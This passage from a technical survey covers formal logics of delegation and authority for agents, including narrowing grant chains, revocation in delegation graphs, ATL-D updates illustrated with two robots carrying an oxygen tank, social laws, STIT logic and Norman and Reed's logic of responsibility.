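The core scheme records which agent runs a session, but not which delegator the session is for. Suppose Bob may open a folder and Carol may not, and both delegate to the same agent. If the agent runs a session for Carol in the right part of the organisation, that session meets one condition for access and Bob's delegation meets the other, so the agent can open the folder while working for Carol. A modeller can prevent this by recording the delegator with each session and requiring both conditions to involve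 the same delegator.

Scoped delegation raises the question of whether authority can grow along a chain. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove that it cannot if every step narrows the grant. A grant γ has four relevant parts:

- C, the effects it allows, such as a payment to a named recipient
- O, the obligations to fulfil first, such as obtaining an approval
- X, the constraints on which sources of information may fill in missing details
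- Δ, the conditions under which it is valid, such as a deadline

A grant γ′ is no wider than γ, written γ′ ≤ γ, when C′ ⊆ C, O ⊆ O′, X ⊆ X′ and Δ′ implies Δ. The new grant may differ from γ only by removing effects or adding restrictions.

| Grant to | Effects allowed | Obligation | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| treasurer | pay the rent or a supplier | none | until Friday |
| secretary | pay the rent | chair has approved | until Friday |
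| assistant | pay the rent | chair has approved | until Thursday |

The theorem is that if γ₀ is the first grant and every delegation narrows the one before, then every grant γ in the chain satisfies γ ≤ γ₀, and the system permits no effect outside C₀. The first claim follows by induction on the length of the chain. The first grant is no wider than itself, and if a grant is no wider than γ₀, neither is the next, because inclusion and implication are both transitive. The second claim holds because an enforcement point checks every call against the grant presented with it, and that grant allows only effects in C₀.

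The mathematics is simple, and the theorem's usefulness depends on how realistic its assumptions are. Credentials have to be genuine, and nothing in the text an agent reads may count as a grant. Every effect has to pass through an enforcement point that has the grant's actual clauses, because a credential that reads only "may send mail" leaves out any restriction on the recipient. The theorem limits what the system permits, but it limits what actually happens only if each tool's description includes all of its possible effects. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that such descriptions are hard to obtain for other companies' services.

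Current systems often fall short of the first requirements. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. About 41% exposed tools without authentication. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a standard for delegated access, and found at least one authentication flaw in each. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. One implementation that Wei and Xiong cite took about 0.22 milliseconds per link to verify a chain.

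Even when every assumption holds, the theorem covers which effects are allowed but not how often they occur. In the table, the secretary and the assistant may each pay the rent, so the landlord may receive it twice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the same problem with an agent that may buy one item and lets two helpers buy one each. Its remedy is a shared record in which a helper reserves the purchase before making it. Checking the remaining allowance and reserving it must be a single indivisible step, or both helpers could see that one purchase is left and each buy an item.

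### Withdrawing one of several delegations

Copied authority is harder to take back than a transferred variable, because several chains of delegation may lead to the same agent. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) represents delegations as a directed graph without cycles. *Roots* are the original sources of authority, and an arrow from A to C means A has delegated to C. An agent is authorised if at least one path of valid delegations leads from a root to that agent.

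Let reach(G) be the set of agents that such paths reach in graph G. If someone withdraws a delegation e, the agents who should lose authority are

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

These are exactly the agents for whom *every* path from a root uses e, since removing e leaves an agent with no path if and only if all its paths used e. A program can find these agents by searching the graph twice, once with e and once without it.

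Suppose a root delegates to A and B, both delegate to C, and C delegates to D. The table compares this rule with two others. A *cascade* withdraws authority from the receiver and everyone further down. Under *joint approval*, C needs the delegations from both A and B.

| Delegation withdrawn | One valid path is enough | Cascade | Joint approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | nobody loses authority | C and D | C and D |
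| B to C | nobody loses authority | C and D | C and D |
| both | C and D | C and D | C and D |

A system cannot process simultaneous withdrawals separately and combine the results, as the first column shows. Each withdrawal alone affects nobody, but together they remove C and D. The cascade gives the wrong answer in the first two rows if A and B authorise C independently, but the right answer if C needs authorisation from both. Liu and colleagues restrict their rule to independent authorisation and state that threshold approval needs a different rule.

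Shared agents are common enough for the difference to matter. Liu and colleagues recorded 500 runs of agent workflows across 25 combinations of workflow and input, and in 13 of those combinations some agent had received authority from more than one other agent. A cascade wrongly removed authority in all 320 cases where a shared agent still had another valid delegation. The opposite error can occur when C and D belong to different organisations. If C's organisation searches only its own records, D can keep its authority after C has lost the only delegation that supported D's authority.

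When delegations differ in scope, one has to repeat the calculation for each permission. If A lets C read and edit a file and B lets C only read it, withdrawing A's delegation removes C's right to edit but not its right to read.

Withdrawing authority also does not undo what an agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang point out that nobody can recall information that a recipient already has. If an agent has sent a payment order and received no reply, withdrawing its authority prevents a second attempt but does not show whether the first succeeded. The shared record should list the money as possibly spent until the outcome is known.

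### Permission, ability and joint power

The approaches differ in what happens to the giver's power and in what a positive answer establishes.

| Approach | What the giver keeps | Who can pass the power on | What a positive answer establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCL-PC | nothing | the receiver | what a coalition can bring about |
| DCL-PC with transfer rights | the right to transfer | only the agent with that right | what a coalition can bring about until the next transfer |
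| separate ability and permission | whatever the modeller leaves in place | any agent with the matching right | what agents can do, and whether each step is permitted |
| "speaks for" | everything | the receiver, without limit | a request carries the first principal's authority |
| narrowing grants | everything | the receiver, within its own grant | each permitted effect lies within the first grant |

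The last two rows concern whether a guard should accept a request. The assistant may have a valid chain of authority to pay the rent while the account is empty. Conversely, the insolvent broker can sell the goods although he no longer has the power to do so. Finding out what agents can bring about requires a model of the facts and of who can change them.

Judging several delegations together also requires such a model. Suppose the bank pays only when both the treasurer and the secretary have signed, and nobody can withdraw a signature. Without consulting each other, they each delegate their right to sign to the same assistant. Both chains are valid, each has only one link, and neither exceeds the grant it comes from, but the assistant can now supply both signatures.

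Let t and s stand for the two signatures. Before the delegations, only two of the eight possible coalitions can guarantee t ∧ s, those containing both the treasurer and the secretary. Afterwards, every coalition containing the assistant can guarantee it too, including the assistant alone, which brings the total to five. One can find this by calculating α-abilities, but not by checking each chain separately. Withdrawing either delegation makes the payment require two people again.

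## Granting and revoking actions in games that run over time

Whether the bank pays depends on two facts, each of which a single agent can settle. Two robots carrying a heavy tank are harder to describe. The tank moves only if both push the same way, so neither robot alone controls its position, and where a push to the left takes the tank depends on where it is now. An allocation of variables cannot express either dependence, so the modeller has to list the states of the system, the actions open to each agent and the result of each combination. Changing the agents' powers then means changing who can take which action.

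### States, actions and strategies

A *concurrent game structure* has four parts:

- a finite set of states
- the facts that are true in each state
- for each agent in each state, one or more available actions
- the next state for each state and each *joint action*, which consists of one action per agent

In each state, all agents choose an action simultaneously, and their joint action determines the next state. This repeats forever. A *strategy* gives an agent one available action for each state, and a coalition's strategy consists of one strategy per member. Formulas of Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL) describe what a coalition can enforce with such a strategy.

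| Formula | Coalition C has a strategy that ensures, whatever the others do, that |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ X φ | φ is true in the next state |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ F φ | φ is true now or at some later point |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ G φ | φ is true now and always |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ (φ U ψ) | ψ is true at some point, and φ is true until then |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ (φ R ψ) | ψ is true up to and including the first state where φ is true, or forever if φ never is |

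If φ is objective, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ X φ expresses α-ability over a single step. For the empty coalition, the formulas describe what happens no matter what the agents do.

### Operators for granting and revoking

In ATL the structure never changes. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) adds operators that change which actions are available, and calls the result ATL with Dynamic Actions, or ATL-D. Here a stands for an agent and α for an action, which is unrelated to the α in α-ability.

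- [φ : α → C]⁺ ψ means that ψ is true once every member of C has gained α in all states where φ is true.
- [φ : α → C]⁻ ψ means that ψ is true once every member of C has lost α in all states where φ is true.
- has(a, α) means that agent a has action α in the current state.

The condition φ can be any formula, including one about ability. An update may contain several changes, which take effect together. Their conditions are all evaluated in the structure as it was before the update.

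An action must have a defined result before an agent can gain the ability to take it. The structure therefore specifies the next state even for joint actions that nobody can currently take, and a grant makes some of them possible. The modeller has to decide in advance what each action would do when taken by each agent. ATL-D cannot introduce a new action, although an earlier logic of dictatorial powers, covered in the next section, can.

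Revocations are subject to a restriction called *reasonableness*, which requires every agent to have at least one action. If a revocation would remove all of an agent's actions in some state, the agent keeps them all there. For example, if an agent has only "left" and "right", revoking both in one update changes nothing, but revoking "left" and then "right" leaves it with "right". Because a revocation can fail silently, ¬has(a, α) is worth checking afterwards.

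(An implementer should add a condition to the printed definition of a strategy, which allows an agent to pick actions it does not have. Paths contain only available actions, so a strategy that relied on a missing action would produce no paths and would vacuously enforce everything.)

### Delivering an oxygen tank

In the paper's main example, two robots have to bring an oxygen tank to Bob, who has a respiratory disorder. The salon, the balcony and Bob's room form a circle.

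| Tank is in | Both go left | Both go right | Different directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| salon | balcony | Bob's room | salon |
| balcony | Bob's room | salon | balcony |
| Bob's room | salon | balcony | Bob's room |

The tank starts in the salon. Robot 1 can go left or right, but robot 2 cannot turn and has only "left". So at first the tank either moves left or stays put, depending on what robot 1 chooses. The robots can reach Bob in two steps by way of the balcony, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ F atBob is true in the salon, but ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ X atBob is false.

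Now grant "right" to robot 2 everywhere:

[⊤ : right → {2}]⁺ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ X atBob

This is true in every state. From the salon both robots go right, from the balcony both go left, and in Bob's room they go in different directions, so they stay there.

The pair gains, but robot 1 loses. The table shows who can ensure that the tank is in Bob's room after one step.

| Tank is in | Robot 1, before | Robot 1, after | Both, before | Both, after |
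|---|---|---|---|---|
| salon | no | no | no | yes |
| balcony | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bob's room | yes | no | yes | yes |

Before the grant, robot 1 could also bring the tank from the salon to Bob on its own by going left twice. Afterwards it cannot, because robot 2 may go the other way every time. Robot 2 cannot ensure a one-step arrival from any state, before or after the grant, but it can now keep the tank off the balcony forever by going right in the salon and left in Bob's room.

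That matters because the balcony is warm, and heat is bad for the tank. Galimullin and colleagues keep it off the balcony until it has reached Bob by also revoking "left" from robot 1 everywhere except in Bob's room:

[⊤ : right → {2}]⁺ [¬atBob : left → {1}]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ (atBob R ¬warm)

The formula is true in the salon. After both updates, the structure looks like this:

| Tank is in | Robot 1 can go | Robot 2 can go | Tank's next place |
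|---|---|---|---|
| salon | right | left or right | salon or Bob's room |
| balcony | right | left or right | balcony or salon |
| Bob's room | left or right | left or right | any of the three |

From the salon, the tank can reach the balcony only through Bob's room. But the formula does not guarantee that the tank ever reaches Bob, because R does not require it. Revoking "left" from robot 1 without first granting "right" to robot 2 would make the robots pull in opposite directions. The tank would then stay in the salon forever, and the formula would still be true. A better goal adds ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ F atBob.

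The revocation is also broader than necessary. Revoking "left" only in the salon, with the condition ¬atBob ∧ ¬warm, still keeps the tank off the balcony and preserves the one-step route from the balcony back to Bob. Either robot could lose "left", and the choice determines who is in charge of the delivery.

| "Left" revoked in the salon from | Tank's next place | Who can ensure arrival in one step |
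|---|---|---|
| nobody | any of the three | only both together |
| robot 1 | salon or Bob's room | robot 2 alone |
| robot 2 | salon or Bob's room | robot 1 alone |
| both | Bob's room | nobody needs to: it happens anyway |

In the second row, robot 2 can also withhold the tank indefinitely. All three revocations satisfy the safety formula, so checking only that formula would not reveal the difference.

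### Who gains from a new action

Robot 1's losses follow a general rule. Suppose agent a gains an action in some states and nothing else changes. For an objective goal φ, a coalition that contains a keeps every one-step guarantee it had and may gain new ones, while a coalition without a gains none and may lose some.

A grant changes neither the facts in any state nor the result of any joint action, so φ is true in the same states as before.

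- *C contains a.* Suppose C had a joint choice that led to a φ-state whatever the outsiders did. That choice is still available. The outsiders have the same actions as before, so the possible next states are the same, and the choice still works.
- *C does not contain a.* Suppose C has such a choice after the grant. C's own actions have not changed, so the choice was available before. The outsiders now have every action they had then, and possibly more, so a choice that works against them now also worked then.

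Revoking an agent's action reverses the effects of granting it, so coalitions that contain the agent can only lose abilities and all others can only gain them. Every coalition belongs to one of these two groups, so this rule, unlike the gain-and-loss result for variables, doesn't guarantee that any coalition's abilities stay the same. With n agents, each group contains half of the 2ⁿ coalitions.

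The argument also covers F, G, U and R if these operators apply to objective formulas, with "strategy" in place of "choice" and "paths" in place of "next states". If several agents gain actions at once, the first half applies to coalitions that contain all of them and the second to coalitions that contain none. A coalition that contains only some of them can gain or lose.

The rule fails when the goal is itself about ability. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ X ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ X atBob means that the robots can reach a state from which robot 1 alone can ensure arrival in one step. In the salon, this is true before robot 2 gains "right", because the robots can go to the balcony. It is false afterwards, even though the pair includes robot 2, the recipient, because robot 1 can no longer ensure arrival alone from anywhere.

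### Moving an action is not always moving a power

A handover can sometimes be modelled by revoking an action from one agent and granting it to another. In the original tank example, this works for "right". If robot 1 loses "right" and robot 2 gains it, robot 2 decides whether the tank moves left or stays, as robot 1 did before.

It fails for "left". Robot 2 already has "left", so the grant changes nothing, and robot 1 now has only "right". The robots therefore always pull in opposite directions. Robot 1 has lost the power to bring the tank to Bob, robot 2 has not gained it, and even together they cannot do it.

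An action can also have different effects depending on who takes it. If a door opens only to agent 1's fingerprint, revoking "press the sensor" from agent 1 and granting it to agent 2 means that nobody can open the door.

An example with four variables shows what a faithful transfer requires. Each state is a valuation, and each action flips a set of variables. An agent can flip any set of variables it controls, including the empty set. In the table, {p, q} is the action that flips both p and q.

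| | Agent 1's actions | Agent 2's actions |
|---|---|---|
| at the start | ∅, {p}, {q}, {p, q} | ∅, {r} |
| after a transfer of p | ∅, {q} | ∅, {r}, {p}, {p, r} |
| after moving every action that flips p | ∅, {q} | ∅, {r}, {p}, {p, q} |

In the last row, agent 2 can make p false or make r true but cannot do both in one step, whereas after a real transfer it could. It has also gained an unintended influence over q. Reproducing 1 ⇝_p 2 requires revoking {p} and {p, q} from agent 1 and granting {p} and {p, r} to agent 2. The two sets of actions differ because an agent that controls p can flip it together with any other variables it controls, and agent 1 controls q while agent 2 controls r.

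### Two pairs of structures that show what ATL cannot express

One can eliminate transfers from any DCL-PC formula, but no such procedure exists for ATL-D. Galimullin and colleagues prove that some ATL-D formulas have no equivalent in ATL, and that granting and revoking cannot replace each other. Both proofs need only one agent and two actions.

For granting, compare two structures in which p is true at the start and α leads back to the starting state. In the first, β does too, and there is no other state. In the second, β would lead to a state where p is false, but the agent does not have β. The formula

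[⊤ : β → {a}]⁺ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ X ¬p

is false in the first and true in the second. No ATL formula distinguishes them, because in both the agent can only remain where p is true.

The same pair of structures is meant to show that formulas with revocations but no grants cannot express this either. The printed version fails because the agent has β only in the first structure, so has(a, β) is true there and false in the second. The proof works if β is made unavailable in the first structure too. The agent then has exactly one action in each structure, so has(a, β) is false in both and no revocation can take effect.

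The proof for revoking, in the extended version of the paper, uses two structures with two states each. In one, α leaves the state unchanged and β switches between a p-state and a ¬p-state. In the other, the roles of the actions are swapped. Starting in the p-state, an agent that loses β can no longer reach ¬p in the first structure but still can in the second. ATL formulas do not name actions, so they cannot distinguish the two structures. Formulas that only grant actions cannot distinguish them either, because the agent already has both actions.

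### The cost of checking an update and of finding one

To check a given update, the algorithm finds the states where each condition is true, adds or removes the actions there, and continues in the updated structure. A formula contains at most as many updates as symbols, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Galimullin and colleagues prove that model checking is *P-complete*, as it already was for ATL, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

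As with PDL, "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the whole structure, which here has an entry for each joint action in each state. The flipping version of the small case has 16 states and three agents with 16 conceivable actions each, so its structure has 65,536 entries, compared with eight in a DCL-PC model. The polynomial bound is therefore no reason to switch to ATL-D if control over variables describes a system correctly.

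Finding an update that achieves a goal is harder. The *bounded update existence problem* asks whether some sequence of grants and revocations, of total length at most n, makes a given formula true. Galimullin and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete, whether one allows grants, revocations or both. It is in NP because one can guess the sequence and check it in polynomial time, if n is measured by its value rather than its number of digits.

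To prove hardness for grants, they translate 3SAT, the standard problem of satisfying a list of clauses with three literals each. Take

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄)

The corresponding structure has one agent, a state for each clause, literal and variable, and two final states, "true" and "false". From a clause the agent can go to any of its literals, and from there to the literal's variable, where it gets stuck. Granting one action in the state for x₂ lets the agent reach "true", and granting another lets it reach "false". The goal requires every clause to have a literal whose variable leads to the value that makes the literal true and not to the other value. Granting the first action at both x₂ and x₄ meets this goal and corresponds to making both variables true. In general, a suitable update exists exactly when the clauses are satisfiable.

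The bound n keeps the changes small, but an incomplete goal can still lead to a useless answer. If the goal is only to keep the tank off the balcony until it reaches Bob, a search could return a single revocation that leaves the tank stuck in the salon.

### Social laws

Long before ATL-D, computer scientists studied revocation under the name *social laws*. A social law forbids certain actions so that the system behaves well, much as traffic rules prevent collisions. Moses, Shoham and Tennenholtz were the first to investigate how to design such laws for artificial agents. *Social Laws in Alternating Time*, by van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, distinguishes laws that a designer fixes in advance from laws that emerge while the system is running, as agents learn from or copy one another, and deals with the first kind.

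Their laws specify a goal φ and the actions each agent is forbidden to take in each state. A law is *effective* if ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G φ is true once the forbidden actions are removed. Like a revocation in ATL-D, a law must leave every agent at least one action in each state.

These laws cannot be translated directly into ATL-D, because ATL-D picks out states by formulas, and a law may treat differently two states that no formula distinguishes. In a finite structure, we can fix this by giving each state a new proposition that is true only in that state. Galimullin and colleagues prove that a law is then effective exactly when the corresponding revocation makes ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G φ true.

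The laws in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer 2024) are simpler to translate. They state the conditions under which an agent may take an action, so one revokes the action wherever its condition is false. "Robot 1 may go left only in Bob's room" becomes [¬atBob : left → {1}]⁻, the revocation from the tank example. A condition can also concern ability, for instance that a robot may leave a room only if the pair could get back in one step. Galimullin and Kuijer show that finding a suitable law is NP-complete, which was already known for conditions about facts alone, so allowing conditions about ability does not move the problem into a higher complexity class.

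*A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) turns the search into constraints on 0-1 variables. A variable records whether a given formula is true in a given state under the law, and the constraints encode the meaning of the ATL operators. This approach is promising for larger systems because good general-purpose solvers exist for such constraints.

Modelling a law as revoking an action assumes that everyone obeys the law, because the forbidden action becomes impossible. Studying violations requires keeping ability and permission separate, as the logic of Herzig and colleagues does.

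### Policies that change the rules as play goes on

Two related logics change other parts of the game. In *Action Models for Coalition Logic*, Galimullin and Ågotnes (2022) represent an update as an *action model*, a policy in the form of a small game structure. Each policy state has a condition that determines where in the original game it applies. Each state of the updated game pairs a game state with a policy state whose condition is true there. A joint action leads from one pair to another if it makes the corresponding move in both the game and the policy. If the game and the policy conflict, the system stays in its current state.

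In one example, two agents are in a state where they receive a prize. In the only other state, they do not. Each agent picks 0 or 1. If the numbers match, the state switches, and if they differ, it stays the same. Under a new policy, these rules continue if agent 1 picks 0. If agent 1 picks 1, the policy moves to a stage in which every joint action earns a prize.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Old rules | With the policy |
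|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no prize | no prize, and the old rules continue |
| 0, 1 | prize | prize, and the old rules continue |
| 1, 0 | prize | prize now and forever |
| 1, 1 | no prize | conflict: prize, and they choose again under the policy |

The policy gives both agents more power without giving either a new action. Under the old rules, neither could guarantee even the next prize alone. With the policy, agent 1 can secure a prize forever by always picking 1, and agent 2 can secure the next one by picking 1. Both guarantees depend on the last row. If the old rules prevailed in a conflict, the agents would lose the prize when both picked 1, and neither guarantee would hold. Galimullin and Ågotnes call their rule conservative and leave alternatives to future work. Whether it suits a real system depends on what that system does when an old rule and a new one conflict.

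The updated game has five states instead of two because what happens next now depends on agent 1's earlier choice. A grant or revocation in ATL-D never adds a state, so it cannot introduce this kind of dependence.

The 2022 logic is strictly more expressive than Coalition Logic. It is incomparable with ATL, since each can express something the other cannot. ATL lacks action models, while the truth of a formula in the 2022 logic depends only on states within a fixed number of steps. The 2022 logic cannot express ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G p because, for any formula, a ¬p-state could lie one step beyond that formula's limit.

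Model checking is PSPACE-complete, even with a single agent. The hardness proof relies on updates that offer a choice between action models, and the complexity without such choices remains open. (The printed algorithm builds and stores each updated game, and its memory bound overlooks that the sizes multiply. Twenty successive policies with two states each can produce a game with over a million times as many states. The PSPACE result survives if one works out each pair only when the evaluation needs it.)

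### Changing facts, transitions and states one at a time

*Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a logic for editing a structure piece by piece. The logic has names for individual states, and its three basic updates change a fact in a state, redirect a joint action to a different next state, and add a state. It is strictly more expressive than ATL.

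This logic has no operator for granting or revoking actions, because every agent always has every action. One can imitate a missing action by giving it the same results as an action the agent does have. In the tank example, robot 2's "right" would at first work like "left". Granting "right" would then take six changes, redirecting two joint actions in each of three states, whereas ATL-D needs only one change. Unlike ATL-D, however, this logic can describe a designer solving the heat problem by making *warm* false on the balcony, perhaps with an awning, without changing anyone's abilities.

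| | ATL-D | Action models | *Changing the Rules of the Game* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update changes | who has which action | where joint actions lead, with extra states if needed | facts, where joint actions lead, and the set of states |
| It applies | wherever a condition is true | wherever a condition is true | in the states it names |
| Goals can concern | any number of steps | a fixed number of steps | any number of steps |
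| Model checking | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | P-complete, or PSPACE-complete if updates can offer a choice |
| Finding a bounded update | NP-complete | not settled | NP-complete |

ATL-D is the natural first choice for a change in permissions or skills, because its updates are stated in terms of agents and actions and can be reused across structures. Action models suit a new protocol whose later rules depend on earlier moves, and the piecewise logic suits repairs to a particular design. Galimullin and colleagues leave a full comparison of these languages' expressive power to future work.

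In all three, the change comes from outside the game. *Obstruction logics* instead include an opponent who disables transitions during play, subject to a limit on their total cost. *On Angels and Demons* (2026) extends this approach to agents who add transitions as well as remove them. The players of an ATL-D game cannot yet make such changes themselves. For example, robot 1 has no move that teaches robot 2 to turn or stops it from turning.

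## Giving one agent control over another agent's choices

Robot 1 has no power over whether robot 2 turns, but people often claim this kind of power over one another. A treasurer "gets" the secretary to pay the rent, or an officer "makes" a soldier open a gate. These claims are about the other agent's choice as well as the rent or the gate. Expressing them requires a formula in which one agent brings about another agent's act.

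### Choices as sets of possible futures

*STIT* logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that", is one of the main formal accounts of action in philosophy. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, describe its models, which have four ingredients:

- *Moments* form a tree that branches only towards the future.
- A *history* is a complete path through the tree, or one way for everything to turn out.
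- *Choice cells* represent each agent's options at a moment. They divide up the histories that pass through it. By choosing, an agent narrows the future to one cell, but it cannot pick a single history within the cell.
- *Independence* is the assumption that the agents' choices never exclude one another. If we take one cell from each agent, in any combination, at least one history lies in all of them.

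In *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, Broersen and Meyer (2014) interpret independence as freedom of choice, because no agent's choice can impair another's capacity to choose. They distinguish this freedom from freedom of will and freedom of action.

A formula is true or false at a moment in a particular history, since different histories through the same moment contain different choices.

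| Formula | True at a moment in a history when |
|---|---|
| □A | A is true in every history through that moment, or in other words A is *settled* |
| [1 stit] A | A is true in every history in agent 1's current choice cell |
| [1 dstit] A | [1 stit] A is true and A is not settled |

The last operator, the *deliberative* one, excludes outcomes that are already settled. *Session 9*, a set of teaching notes from Ruhr University Bochum, gives the example of rain that is already settled. Every agent then sees to it that it rains under the plain operator, but no agent does under the deliberative one.

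### Why the nested statement fails

Suppose the treasurer either orders the secretary to pay the rent or says nothing, and the secretary either pays or does not. With one history for each combination, there are four:

| | Secretary pays | Secretary does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Treasurer gives the order | rent paid | rent unpaid |
| Treasurer says nothing | rent paid | rent unpaid |

The treasurer chooses a row of a table and the secretary chooses a column. The statement "the secretary sees to it that the rent is paid" is true in the left column and false in the right. The treasurer could see to it that this statement is true only if it were true across a whole row. Every row has a cell in the right column, so the treasurer cannot do this.

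The same obstacle arises in every STIT model. Suppose [1 stit][2 stit] A is true in history h, and let k be any history through the same moment.

1. By independence, some history m lies both in agent 1's cell containing h and in agent 2's cell containing k.
2. Since m is in agent 1's cell with h, [2 stit] A is true in m.
3. A is therefore true throughout agent 2's cell containing m, and k is in that cell.

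Because k could be any history, A is settled. So agent 1 can see to it that agent 2 sees to it that A only if A was going to be true whatever anybody did.

With the deliberative operator, the nested statement [1 dstit][2 dstit] A is contradictory. It implies [1 stit][2 stit] A, so A is settled. But it also implies [2 dstit] A, which requires that A is not settled.

The converse of the first result is trivial, because a settled fact is true in every cell of every agent. Balbiani and colleagues can therefore treat □A as an abbreviation of [1 stit][2 stit] A when there are at least two agents. They also show that satisfiability is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more. NEXPTIME is defined like NP, but with exponential instead of polynomial time, and it contains PSPACE, the complexity class of CL-PC satisfiability.

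The result still holds when one agent chooses before the other, as when an order comes before the act. Chellas (1992), in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, describes a further condition in the STIT theory of Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff, under which an agent cannot choose now between histories that separate only later. Suppose the treasurer's choice today ensures that tomorrow the secretary will see to it that the rent is paid. Under this condition, all the histories through tomorrow's moment lie in the treasurer's chosen cell today, so the rent is paid in all of them. Payment is then settled before the secretary chooses, so he does not deliberately see to it.

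The treasurer can still ensure that tomorrow the secretary *can* see to it that the rent is paid. A transfer in DCL-PC has this kind of effect, since it changes what the receiver can do without determining what the receiver will do.

The problem also arises in games. Boudou and Lorini (2018), in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, interpret STIT formulas on the structures used for ATL. Ciardelli (2026), in *Inquisitive Action Logic*, proves that independence holds in every such structure. Whatever action each agent takes, the result of the joint action is among the outcomes that each individual action leaves possible.

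### Giving up independence

If the secretary cannot refuse an order, the top right cell of the table disappears and three histories remain. In the history where the treasurer gives the order, the secretary pays, and this holds throughout the treasurer's cell. It does not hold in the history where the treasurer says nothing and the secretary does not pay. So [treasurer dstit][secretary dstit] paid is true in the history where the treasurer gives the order.

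However, the same model also gives the secretary power over the treasurer. The secretary does not pay only in the history where the treasurer gives no order, so by not paying he deliberately sees to it that she stays silent. Removing a combination of choices shows only that the two choices are incompatible, whereas a model of command must also show which one constrains the other.

Chellas had proposed an operator without independence more than twenty years before his 1992 paper. In his models, each agent has a set of alternative histories that are under its control or respond to its actions. The agent sees to it that A when A is true in all of them. No condition connects one agent's alternatives to another's, so nested statements can be true without A being settled. They obey a principle that Chellas calls Q:

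if 1 sees to it that 2 sees to it that A, then 1 sees to it that A

This is the legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se* (whoever acts through another acts himself). The principle also holds in deliberative STIT, but only because its antecedent is never true. Chellas's operator has a different defect, which he came to regard as objectionable. It implies that every agent sees to whatever is settled, such as the fact that it is raining.

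One could also relax independence for only some variables. Grossi and colleagues propose, as future work, stating that two agents are independent with respect to a given set of variables. The secretary could then be bound by orders about the rent and free in everything else.

### Passing on a task

Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, keep the nested statements and change their subject from choice to responsibility. S₁A means that agent 1 is responsible for achieving the state of affairs A. T₁α means that agent 1 is responsible for the action α being done, whether by itself or by someone else. (As in ATL-D, α stands for an action.)

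| Name | Axiom |
|---|---|
| success | S₁A → A |
| conjunction | S₁(A ∧ B) ↔ S₁A ∧ S₁B |
| consistency | S₁A → ¬S₁¬A |
| delegated state | S₁S₂A → S₁A |
| delegated action | S₁T₂α → T₁α |

Provably equivalent states are interchangeable inside S, and T obeys the same laws as S for actions. The logic has no rule of necessitation, so agents are not automatically responsible for logical truths.

The axiom for delegated states is redundant. By success, S₂A is equivalent to S₂A ∧ A, so S₁S₂A implies S₁(S₂A ∧ A), which implies S₁A by conjunction. The axiom for delegated actions is not redundant, because it lets us derive an action from a state.

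The same reasoning makes an agent responsible for every logical consequence of what it is responsible for. Someone responsible for the rent being paid is also responsible for either the rent or the gas bill being paid, and for every tautology. Leaving out necessitation therefore exempts an agent from responsibility for tautologies only if the agent is responsible for nothing.

In this logic, the treasurer delegates the payment as follows:

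1. She orders the secretary to be responsible for paying the rent.
2. The order commits him to her, provided that she has the authority to give it.
3. He adopts a strategy for getting the rent paid and follows it, either by paying or by having someone else pay.
4. A special rule then makes the treasurer responsible for his being responsible, which is S_treasurer T_secretary α.
5. By success he is responsible for the payment, and by the axiom for delegated actions so is she.

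In the third step, Norman and Reed require more than the right result. If the rent was paid by accident, or would have been paid anyway, the secretary has not carried out the order in their sense.

Success gives "responsible" a narrower meaning than it has in ordinary speech. If the rent stays unpaid, T_secretary α is false, so the formula cannot express that the secretary is to blame. A modeller who wants to assign blame must keep a record of the commitment from the second step, because only that commitment remains.

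The secretary may delegate further, in which case the same steps repeat with him as the giver. To forbid this, the treasurer can add a condition to her order:

T_secretary α ∧ "for every other agent z, ¬S_secretary T_z α"

The condition forbids the secretary from bringing it about that someone else is responsible, but it does not forbid someone else from paying on their own initiative. Unlike the limits on delegation in access control, it does not rely on a special "delegate" action, so it covers requests, hints and commands.

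### Tasks for a group

An order to a group may require every member to act, as in "all of you stand up", or only one, as in "someone shut the door". Norman and Reed cover both cases with a minimum team size n. Everyone in the group is responsible for there being n members who are each responsible for the task.

Suppose at least two of agents 1, 2 and 3 must attend a meeting, and call attending μ. Each of the three is then responsible for the following state:

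(T₁μ ∧ T₂μ) ∨ (T₁μ ∧ T₃μ) ∨ (T₂μ ∧ T₃μ)

If agents 1 and 3 agree to go and agent 3 falls ill, only the first option is left, so agents 1 and 2 can both work out that they have to attend. With only a plain list of individual duties, agent 2 would not know to step in.

Team size matters less than it seems when the task is to bring about a state of affairs. Suppose Alice and John must ensure that at least one of them is responsible for a presentation being ready. An agent can be responsible only for something that is true, so if one of them is responsible, the presentation is ready. Since responsibility extends to consequences, Alice and John are then both responsible for the presentation being ready, even if John only made sure that Alice would prepare it. The same holds for every team size. To record who did the work, one should formulate the task as an action, because the axioms don't have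 this consequence for actions.

### Making one agent a dictator

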